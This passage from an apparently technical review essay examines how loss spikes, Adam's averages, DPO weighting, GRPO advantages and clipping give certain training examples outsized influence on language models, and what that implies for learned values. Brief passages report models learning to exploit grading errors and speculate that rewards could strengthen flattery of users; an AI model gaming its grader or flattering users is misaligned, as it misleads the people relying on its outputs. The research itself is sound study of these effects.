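They found the same pattern in language models. A transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven loss spikes while training on artificial reasoning problems. Before each spike, the second-moment estimate for some parameters shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the β2 of 0.999, as it would if new gradients added almost nothing to the estimate. The curvature of the loss along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's step sizes, stayed above the stability limit for three steps in a row at each of the seven spikes and at no other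 time. Lowering β2 to 0.9 largely prevented the spikes. In a model with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text, spikes became less frequent as β2 fell from 0.999 to 0.9 and 0.85.

The proof covers only the single-parameter case, and measuring curvature takes a great deal of computation above about 200 million parameters. Bai and colleagues expect that the shape of the loss and Adam's memory both contribute to spikes in large models. But a fixed loss function with no separate examples can produce a spike, so a spike alone is not evidence that the model was trained on an unusual example.

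Lowering β2 also shortens Adam's memory, so Adam gives less weight to rare large gradients. This weakness is behind the counterexample of Reddi and colleagues. A developer who lowers β2 to avoid spikes therefore also reduces the effect of rare experiences.

Because of the longer memory, a single example can have a large effect. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Molybog and colleagues, who found that gradients and second-moment estimates in the early layers of large models can decay almost to zero and then spike when a large gradient arrives. After a quiet period like this, many parameters take unusually large steps at once. The example that arrives then has a large effect because of its timing, and a different example could have had a similar effect.

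### Examples that pull in opposite directions

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) give training examples a larger role. They trained an image network with plain gradient descent on the whole data set and recorded how much the loss on each picture rose or fell at every step. The largest changes came from pairs of small groups of pictures that shared a strong feature but had different labels. For example, many pictures with a bright blue sky show planes, but others show birds or ships.

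Suppose 70 of 100 pictures with a blue sky show planes and 30 show birds, and the network can so far detect only the sky. It settles at a probability of 70 per cent for a plane. Each plane picture pulls that probability up with a strength of 0.3 and each bird picture pulls it down with a strength of 0.7, so each group pulls with a total strength of 21. The two pulls cancel in the average gradient, although each picture's own gradient is large.

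As training continues, the network becomes more sensitive to such features, and a small change in its parameters has a larger effect on its answers. Each step then overshoots the balance. After one step the network gives "plane" too much probability for every blue picture, and after the next it gives too little. The swings grow until the loss on these few pictures is large enough to make the overall loss spike.

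Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this explanation by showing the network a plain block of sky blue during training. The probability it assigned to "plane" first rose, then swung up and down from step to step, as they had predicted. They found similar behaviour in several image networks and in language models. In text, one pair of groups differed in whether punctuation came before or after the closing quotation mark.

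Examples whose gradients cancel can therefore still affect training by limiting the step size. In the network whose output is w × x, with half the squared error as the loss, each example has a curvature of x². If 98 per cent of the examples have an input of 1 and 2 per cent have an input of 10, the average curvature is 0.98 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98, and the 2 per cent supply two-thirds of it. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the average curvature, so these few examples lower the limit from about 2 to about 0.67.

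The two explanations are compatible. Adam's second-moment estimate can determine when the steps become too large, while the opposing groups determine which examples' losses rise most. In Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiments, however, Adam moved more smoothly than SGD, so it may handle such groups better until that estimate decays too far. The examples they identified were ordinary pictures with correct labels, so removing them would not remove bad data, and the next most strongly opposed groups might take their place.

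### Rounding errors

Some failures come from the way computers store numbers. Chen and colleagues studied "time-bomb spikes", in which a model trains normally for a long time before its loss starts to rise and never recovers. They traced these to the last layer, which scores each possible next token.

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. SGD's updates to different tokens sum to zero, so the average of the token parameters in the output layer stays constant. Adam divides each update by a different number, which depends partly on how common the token is, so the average drifts and the scores can become very large. This scaling helps the model learn rare words, but it is also a source of instability.

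The drift would do no harm if the computer stored every score exactly. But between 256 and 512, a common 16-bit format can represent only even numbers, so scores of 0.1 and 0.8 both become 300 after a drift of 300. In tests with models of 28 million parameters, those with the least precise last layer failed first, while those with a 32-bit last layer remained stable. Using SGD with momentum for the last layer alone also prevented the failures. Chen and colleagues provoked these spikes with high learning rates, so the results may not fully carry over to ordinary training of larger models.

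### How long a spike stays in Adam's averages

A loss spike could have lasting effects whatever its cause. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied sudden jumps in the gradients of individual parameters during the first 1,000 steps of training, in language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Some gradients were up to 1,000 times their typical size. The jumps came with small, easily overlooked bumps in the loss. Jumps were less frequent in cleaner text, which suggests that the data contribute to them.

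In a simulation, Adam received random gradients with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, then a single gradient of 10. The running average of gradients took about 50 steps to recover, but the running average of squared gradients was still too high after more than 200.

Suppose v has settled at 0.11, its usual level for these gradients, before the spike. With β2 at 0.999, the spike raises v to 0.21, which makes the parameter's next steps about 28 per cent smaller than normal. After another 200 steps, they are still about 24 per cent smaller. With β2 at 0.95, the steps are 85 per cent smaller at first, but the effect has almost disappeared after 200 steps.

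The spike also moves the parameter directly, about as far as 70 ordinary steps would when β2 is 0.999. If the large gradient pointed the wrong way, the ordinary gradients that follow have to reverse this movement with smaller steps than usual.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether spikes do harm by setting the spiked gradients to zero in a 60-million-parameter model. The model predicted text better at the end of training as a result. Their optimizer, SPAM, regularly resets both of Adam's averages and shrinks extreme gradients without changing their direction. It consistently did better than Adam in their pretraining and fine-tuning tests.

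This is good evidence that spikes can have a lasting effect on performance, but it does not show that the model remembered too much of the examples that produced them. The researchers acknowledge that zeroing a gradient also removes useful information about the direction of learning, and they did not test which facts or habits the model lost as a result. Removing extreme signals does not always help, since Chen and colleagues found that overall learning got worse when they left out high-loss tokens.

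### When a spike seems to help

Some research suggests that spikes can improve what a network learns. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) used the term "catapult" for cases where overly large steps throw the network out of a region where the loss curves sharply and it settles in a flatter one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two parameters. If the network's output is w1 × w2 and the target is 1, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) fit equally well, but the curvature, w1² + w2², is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second.

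At a learning rate of 0.95, training is stable only where the curvature is below 2/0.95, or about 2.11. In the paper's example, training starts where the curvature is above this limit, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then settle where the curvature is 2.01. The spike has a lasting effect, since the network ends at a different solution, but the step size and the shape of the loss determine which one. It is not yet known whether spikes in large language models work this way.

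Rosenfeld and Risteski describe a related benefit. When they trained a network at an ordinary learning rate, the swings between planes and other pictures with a blue sky gradually made it rely less on the sky. At a very small learning rate, the swings did not occur, and the network's internal response to the sky kept growing. Instability can therefore weaken a shortcut that works for most examples but fails on others. If a model's values depend on such shortcuts, spikes might weaken an unwanted one, though nobody has tested this.

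In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described a more disputed case, the slingshot. Networks that already fitted their training examples perfectly went through repeated loss spikes while their accuracy on new examples jumped. This late jump is an instance of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The observation suggested that the spikes helped the networks find a better solution.

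Later work points to rounding errors instead. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) found that the spikes disappeared when the loss was calculated with 64-bit numbers. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains why. When the network becomes almost certain of the right answer, the gradient for that answer rounds to zero while the gradients for wrong answers don't, which upsets the balance between them. With a corrected loss, networks grokked faster and without spikes. In one test, a spike under the ordinary loss cut accuracy on new examples from 61 to 23 per cent, while accuracy under the corrected loss rose smoothly to 85 per cent.

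A slingshot may still have lasting effects. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) suggests that it leaves some of the network's units permanently inactive, which makes the network effectively smaller. This is a hypothesis, and the paper's authors know of no earlier study of the connection.

Bai and colleagues studied loss spikes in a small transformer that learned a rule from 1,800 sequences. After some spikes, training continued as before. After others, the loss on new examples fell quickly, stopped improving, or never recovered. Adam's steps had passed the same stability limit in all these cases, so knowing how a spike starts isn't enough to predict its effect on the model.

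### How developers handle spikes

Developers of large models try to prevent spikes with methods such as a lower β2, penalties on large scores, and layers that keep the network's internal numbers within a normal range. When a spike still occurs, the response depends on how long it lasts. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on training the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes of a few steps, which do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. For *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, developers let training continue through a narrow spike but went back to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones.

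The K2-Horizon team used an automatic monitor that checked every 30 minutes for ten consecutive steps with a high loss and at least one very high value. If it found them, it restarted training from a checkpoint before the first of these steps. Engineers went back further when the spike kept returning. In one case, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back more than 2,000 steps, and the loss did not spike when training covered the same steps again.

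The largest K2-Horizon model had 376 loss spikes during pretraining. Of these, 222 (59 per cent) occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded, so what the model learned during them did not carry over to the finished version. Most of the remaining spikes were short.

The learning-rate schedule also seems to affect when spikes occur. In the five K2-Horizon models with a constant learning rate, spikes occurred throughout pretraining. In the smallest model, whose rate fell gradually, 91 per cent of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of the run. The K2-Horizon team thinks the constant rate probably caused the late spikes. A spike near the end of training would leave less time to repair any damage.

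The way developers handle a loss spike can affect which examples influence the model. Skipping a batch, as Google did with PaLM, means the model learns from none of its examples, including the ordinary ones. Ling's developers skipped the update but put the data back at random points later in training, and lowered the learning rate if the spike persisted. Returning to a checkpoint and training on the same data again also keeps the examples. If some kind of text often appeared in spiking batches, skipping them would gradually reduce its influence, which is the opposite of letting shocking examples dominate.

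### Gradient jumps in risky and safe fine-tuning

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on values. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, though some runs started with safe advice instead. The data contained 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. To see whether the training had broader effects, they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, collecting 50 answers to each, and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

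In the run for which Rao and colleagues report gradient lengths, the length jumped at about steps 700 and 1,400, when the data switched from risky to safe advice and back. Gradients were also smaller on safe advice than on risky. The researchers suggest that the model may resist learning risky behaviour and so need larger updates.

The jumps at the switches show that the model had given the new answers low probability, but not that its values changed at those moments, because any sudden change in the type of answer could produce a jump. A model that had just learned to reply in French would also have large errors if the next batch were in German. The gradient also jumped when the data became safer, so its length doesn't indicate whether the model's behaviour is improving.

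The behavioural results confirm that abrupt changes in training can occur without changes in behaviour. The gradient jumped again near step 200 without a corresponding change in the rate of harmful answers. Sudden changes in the direction of the parameter updates also did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

At first, harmful answers became much rarer after only 40 safe examples, and in some runs they stayed rare even when the model trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths were similar, the apparent lasting protection disappeared, and the model could learn the harmful behaviour again. Answer length may have affected the gradients too, since averaging over more tokens usually makes a gradient less noisy.

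### How far the comparison with trauma holds

The evidence rarely shows a loss spike acting like a traumatic memory, which concerns a particular event, such as an attack, and can bring back fear when something reminds the person of it. The same data can produce a spike from one checkpoint and none from another, and an ordinary word can have an enormous loss because the network is already unstable. When a wide spike pushes every benchmark score towards chance, a head injury is a closer comparison.

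The veterans with PTSD raised their learning rates more after a surprise, whereas Adam takes smaller steps after an unusually large gradient until its average of squared gradients falls back. Even so, the large gradient may already have moved the parameters a long way.

The comparison between loss spikes and human reactions to events works best for the conditions before a spike. After a long period of small gradients, Adam's effective step size can grow so much that an ordinary batch has an unusually large effect, much as a person's state can determine how strongly an event affects them. The comparison is weaker after the spike, because the network may recover or reach a solution that has little to do with that batch, and developers often undo the spike by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

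Researchers could test directly whether a spike changes values. They could start from a checkpoint just before a spike, let some copies of the model train through it, and train others on the same data with a smaller learning rate for those few steps. Once all the copies had reached the same loss, researchers could compare how the copies choose in moral dilemmas and whether they refuse harmful requests. To test whether the content of the spiking batch mattered, they would also need copies trained on a different batch at the moment of instability. The K2-Horizon team has released checkpoints, pretraining data and training code that researchers could start from.

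## Hidden weights in preference training and reinforcement learning

Post-training algorithms weight examples unequally at every step, through ordinary terms in their formulas. This is harder to notice than a loss spike, which developers can see on a chart and respond to. These algorithms are especially relevant because companies use them to give models values. But most experiments on these hidden weights have measured skill at mathematics or logic puzzles, so extending the results to values is an inference.

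### How DPO weights a pair of answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a form of preference optimization that compares the model with a frozen copy from before DPO began. For each pair of answers, the margin measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred one:

margin = β × (rise in log-probability of the preferred answer − rise in log-probability of the rejected answer)

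The constant β is often 0.1. The loss is ln(1 + e^−margin), and its slope gives the pair's weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^margin)

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, in proportion to this weight. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.88, and one that it ranks correctly by 2 has a weight of 0.12, so the first counts about seven times as much. The margin is measured relative to the frozen copy, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however badly the original model ranked it.

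The weighting lets training move on from pairs the model has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weighting could make the model degenerate.

This weighting also amplifies labelling errors. Suppose 100 similar pairs compare an honest answer with a flattering one, and the labellers labelled ten of them the wrong way round. At first the 90 correct pairs have nine times the total weight of the mislabelled ones. As the model learns to prefer the honest answers, the correct pairs lose weight and the mislabelled ones gain it. Once the model favours the honest answers by a margin of 2, the correct pairs have a total weight of 10.7 and the mislabelled ones 8.8, or 45 per cent of the total.

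The two sides balance at a margin of 2.2, where 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9. The errors limit how strong the preference becomes but don't reverse it. A model that can tell the pairs apart may learn the ten exceptions individually, and late in training those exceptions have the largest weights. This is arithmetic rather than an experimental result, but it shows how a formula with a sensible purpose can give the most weight to the examples a developer would least want to emphasize.

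### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. It can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor. In 2024, Noam Razin and colleagues used the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and studied which answers became more likely instead.

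Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose a model has a single internal number, h, and gives "No" a score of h, "Never" a score of 2h and "Yes" a score of −h, then converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. When h is 1, the probabilities are about 26, 71 and 4 per cent. A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Training can only do this by lowering h, which reduces the score of "Never" twice as fast as the score of "No". When h reaches −1, "No" is more likely than "Never", but its probability has fallen to 11 per cent, and the probability of "Yes" has risen to 84 per cent.

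Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, where training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They traced it to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Many of the pairs consisted of two refusals, so making the rejected one less likely also made the preferred one less likely. Leaving out the pairs with the most similar answers largely prevented the drop in refusals.

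This experiment is the most relevant one here on preference training, because refusing unsafe requests is close to a learned value. It shows that some preference pairs can have the opposite effect from the one their labels imply. The cause was the direction of their gradients, not the weight that DPO gave them.

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described a related "squeezing effect" in 2025. Suppose a model gives three continuations probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 per cent, and training pushes down only the last. The scores of the other two rise in proportion to their probabilities, so after a step of size 1 the probabilities are about 78, 22 and 0.2 per cent. The second continuation loses a quarter of its probability although training never penalized it. In DPO, the push towards the preferred answer offsets this while both answers share the same preceding text, but they usually diverge after a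 few words.

Reinforcement learning can produce similar effects. Also in 2025, Wenlong Deng and colleagues reported that the probability of correct answers to mathematics problems sometimes barely rose, or even fell, while models were being trained on those answers. Tomihari examined how an update on one answer affects others (*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, 2026). In two models with about 3 billion parameters, the internal representations of unrelated texts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one and 0.66 in the other (1 would mean the same direction). Rewarding a token in one context therefore tends to make it more likely in others too. Since the model generates its own training answers, rewards usually strengthen what it already tends to write. Tomihari measured this effect by the loss of variety in the model's output,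 and did not test values.

### Rare successes in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning in language models. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

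The advantage multiplies the gradient of every token in the answer, so it acts as an example weight that can be negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer in eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65. If four of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets 0.5/0.5 = 1.

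| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total size of the advantages | Total without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |

If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The division also removes the scale of the rewards, much as Adam removes the scale of the gradients. Suppose a reward model scores eight answers for politeness and gives seven of them 0.50 and the eighth 0.51. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, but would get less than 0.01 without the division. A tiny difference that may be noise in the scoring then counts as much as a clear success among failures. This could matter for values because developers often train them with graded scores instead of right and wrong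 answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the division should be removed. Training is supposed to raise the average reward, whose gradient contains no such term. Subtracting the group's mean is harmless because it reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Dividing by a different standard deviation for each prompt changes how much each prompt counts, and favours those that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would avoid this.

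Liu and colleagues also object to GRPO's division by the number of tokens in each answer. Because of it, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so a model can reduce its penalties by making its wrong answers longer. They found the same flaw in five open-source versions of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't contain it.

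Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. In a test on mathematics problems with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it kept wrong answers much shorter than GRPO did while maintaining accuracy. We would expect removing the length division to have this effect, but the experiment removed both divisions at once, so we can't tell from it what effect dividing by the standard deviation had.

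### How large the difficulty bias is

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide that follows Liu and colleagues, warns that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided and the least to contested ones. This is true of the largest single advantage in a group, but not of the group as a whole. As the table shows, the advantages in an evenly split group have a larger total size than those in a group with one success. Dividing by the standard deviation only narrows this gap, raising the one-success group's total from 44 to 66 per cent of the even group's.

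*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes the difference exact. For a prompt with success rate p and a large group, GRPO's extra weight on a small improvement is:

1 / √(p × (1 − p))

This is 2 when p is one half, and 3.02 when p is one eighth. Both algorithms have the same end point, in which the model solves every prompt, but they weight the prompts differently on the way. As with the weights that fade in image classifiers, the difference should matter most when training stops early or when the model can't solve every prompt.

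GRPO can also give rare successes too little weight. If the true success rate is 5 per cent, a success measured against that rate would have an advantage of √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36, but in a group of eight no advantage can exceed 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves a general version of this. Groups in which every answer succeeds or every answer fails contribute nothing to training. In the other groups, the formula gives correct answers too little weight on hard prompts and too much on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

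GRPO gives rare successes more weight than the gradient of the average reward would, but less than it would if it used the true success rate, so whether it overweights them depends on the standard of comparison. The same arithmetic applies to refusals if they earn the reward and a model refuses once in eight attempts, but these papers concern mathematical reasoning.

### Unlikely tokens

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, but unlikely tokens produce larger gradients than likely ones. As in pretraining, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that this pattern holds for a token's gradient at every layer of a network, within limits that depend on the layers.

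To measure this effect, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles and grouped the tokens by probability. Updating only on tokens with a probability below 25 per cent changed the model's predictions in almost the same way as updating on all tokens. It also changed the probabilities of the most likely tokens more than training on those tokens directly did. In rewarded answers, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a probability above 75 per cent became more likely after an update, although all of them should have.

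Yang and colleagues tested two remedies. The first multiplies each token's advantage by:

α × p + (1 − α)

With α at 0.3, this factor is about 0.70 for a token with a 1 per cent probability and 0.97 for one with a 90 per cent probability. This is a mild correction, which reduces the ratio between their gradients from 9.9 to 7.2. The second remedy, Lopti, updates the model on unlikely tokens first, then on likely ones. If the first stage wrongly makes a likely token less likely, that token's gradient grows, so the second stage can correct the error. Reversing the order did worse than plain GRPO, and training eventually collapsed.

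On logic puzzles, the first remedy improved the performance of a model with 3 billion parameters by 35.9 per cent over plain GRPO, the second by 38.5 per cent, and the two together by 46.2 per cent. The gains came mostly from the harder puzzles. On mathematics, the remedies raised average scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and combining them did not help further. The first remedy also needed a different α for each task, and a poorly chosen α could give worse results than no remedy.

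This is dominance in a fairly strict sense, because a minority of tokens determined most of each update and reducing their share improved the result. But the improvement was in reasoning skill, and other work suggests that a model learns the most at uncertain moments in an answer. When a model is learning whether to refuse a request, training may need to stress the few unlikely words at the start of a refusal.

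A large gradient also doesn't necessarily mean a large change in the token's own probability. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, calculated the change after one update. If the model gives a token a probability of 1 − ε, rewarding that token raises its probability by roughly ε² times the learning rate times the advantage. The ε² factor is 0.0001 when ε is 0.01, but 0.25, or 2,500 times as large, when the token is one of two equally likely options. Another reward therefore hardly affects a choice the model already makes almost every time, but it can quickly change one the model makes half the time.

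### Policy clipping

Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO often make several updates on the same batch of answers. To keep the model from moving too far from the version that wrote them, they limit each token separately, unlike gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole batch's gradient. They first calculate a ratio:

ratio = token's probability now / its probability when the model wrote the answer

With the usual limit of 0.2, a token in a rewarded answer stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a penalized answer stops once its ratio drops below 0.8.

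This rule allows likely tokens to rise much more in absolute terms than unlikely ones. A token at 2 per cent can rise only to about 2.4 per cent before its reward stops counting. For a token at 85 per cent, the upper limit would be 102 per cent, which is impossible to reach, so the limit never affects it. A developer who wants the model to explore unusual answers can raise the upper limit without changing the lower one. In 2025, Qiying Yu and colleagues did this in an algorithm called DAPO, where an upper limit of 1.28 times the starting probability lets the 2 per cent token rise to 2.56 per cent.

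Clipping also protects rare tokens, because a penalty stops acting once the same token has fallen to 1.6 per cent. It therefore slows the growth of new behaviour but also keeps a few bad outcomes from eliminating it. For example, if a model reports its own mistakes in 2 per cent of cases, both effects could apply to the words that begin those reports.

### Learning from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report some strange evidence about clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, but rewarded each answer with 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse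 with random rewards.

Before this training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct much more often than the others. After training with random rewards, as many as 95.6 per cent of its answers contained code. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The random rewards therefore seem to have strengthened a useful habit the model already had.

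Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Random rewards produce advantages that average zero, so without clipping the pushes on each token should cancel out. When a token's ratio rises above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, so the average push is downward. When the ratio falls below 0.8, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the average push is upward. If a token starts at a probability of 85 per cent, its ratio can fall below 0.8 but can't exceed 1.2, because that would take its probability above 100 per cent. Clipping can therefore only push it up on average. Over many updates, this would make common habits more common.

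*Spurious Rewards* reports that the gains disappeared on average when clipping was prevented in three ways. But with one of these methods, individual runs varied widely, and some improved. The version published at a 2026 conference still gives clipping as the explanation for the gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and reached a different conclusion. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also found gains in two models outside the Qwen-Math family, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not improve in the same way.

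The factor of 17 is weaker evidence against the original explanation than it looks. Under random rewards the ordinary signal has no consistent direction, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A bias that always pointed the same way would have an equally large effect after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence.

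Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are correct. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the average loss of useful signal is:

n × (G − n) / G

For 16 answers, this loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But in both cases it equals the entire signal that accurate rewards would have provided, so on average nothing useful remains. The formula helps to explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why their accuracy should rise.

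Contamination is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. This suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems in pretraining. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Another replication attempt found no consistent improvement from random rewards. The review concludes that the question is still open.

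The starting score may also have been misleadingly low. Liu and colleagues found that the same model scored 50.6 per cent on these problems with its standard prompt format and 69.0 per cent with no format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a separate post by the team behind the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 per cent. Each of these prompt changes raised the score nearly as much as random rewards did, without altering the model's parameters. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claimed improvements from reinforcement learning should at least exceed the gains from a few worked examples in the prompt.

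Whatever the mechanism, these results suggest that what a model learns from a reward can differ from what the reward measures. The results all concern mathematics, but if random rewards could strengthen a habit of writing code, they might also strengthen a habit of flattering users, though only in a model that already flattered them.

### Training on a single problem

In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues took unequal weighting to an extreme by using reinforcement learning to train a model on a single mathematics problem. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, about as much as it did with roughly 1,200 problems. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points, but most models from other families gained nothing.

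A single problem provides many training experiences, because the model writes new answers to it at every step. At 128 answers per step, a run of 1,000 steps trains the model on 128,000 attempts at the same problem. Learning can also continue after the model has almost mastered the problem. If the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a group of eight answers still contains a failure about 8 per cent of the time, and GRPO gives a lone failure an advantage of −2.65.

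Training on this problem seems to have mainly reinforced ways of reasoning that the model had learned in pretraining. Several other problems also worked when Wang and colleagues used each one alone, so any particular problem had little influence of its own, like one of two near-identical examples.

This fits both Turner's idea that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and the proposal that post-training selects among characters the model can already play. A model's existing tendencies also seem to limit the harm from faulty rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model can't learn to exploit an error in its grading unless it sometimes produces the behaviour that triggers the error. One Llama model resisted learning to exploit such errors even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Whether a model exploits grading errors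 is closer to a measure of conduct than a mathematics score is, but it still doesn't measure values.

Reinforcement learning may do more than amplify, however. RRV and colleagues cite evidence that it can teach models to combine skills in new ways. In their own experiments, a model gained more from reinforcement learning when it had first been trained on several ways of solving each problem. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 6.55 percentage points more of the 2025 problems from AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, than a model that had skipped this step. If values respond in the same way, a reward's effect would depend heavily on the range of behaviour the model could produce before the rewards began.

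## What experiments on learned values show

A few training examples can greatly affect a model's values for several reasons. The algorithm may give each example a large weight. The examples may be a tiny part of the training data but most of the stage that shapes the model's conduct. Or the model may apply what it learned from them far outside their subject. Only the first explanation would support the argument about unequal learning, so it matters which one fits each experiment. Most of the studies below changed which examples a model saw, and few changed how strongly it learned from them.

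### How quickly fine-tuning sets a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the opinions of four language models through post-training. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular points in training, each model answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and a model's stance on a topic was the average of these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92 per cent of the time.

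The researchers fine-tuned each model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI chatbot, or on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. In the smaller Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability came within the margin of error of its eventual peak after only 9 per cent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca changed the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

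The content of the data explains the difference. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, 72.3 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. The models picked up these stances because they were the most common in the data, even though people mainly use both data sets to teach models to follow instructions. The speed of the change doesn't show that the earliest examples had special influence. If every batch contained the same mixture, any other 9 per cent of the data might have had the same effect.

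The researchers then applied three preference-optimization algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, with two popular preference data sets. They conclude that this stage changed the models' values little or not at all, but some of the changes they report are not so small. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.27 under SimPO. This stage had a weaker effect than fine-tuning, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these data sets usually take the same stance and differ in style. Training on a pair of answers that both support immigration pushes the model towards that stance and away from it at the same time.

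To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The same preferences led to different values under different algorithms. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, the smaller Llama model's support for immigration rose by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO, but did not change under PPO.

The algorithms differ in more than their example weights, though. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. SimPO gradually reduces an example's weight once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, but changing the margin made little difference.

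DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration, a stance it rarely took before training, when the preferred answers expressed that stance. The researchers attribute this to weaker gradients for answers that were improbable under the starting model, although DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start. The partial shift could also result from how odds convert to probabilities. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by five, a probability of 50 per cent rises to 83 per cent, but a probability of 5 per cent rises only to 21 per cent.

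### When the common opinion gains

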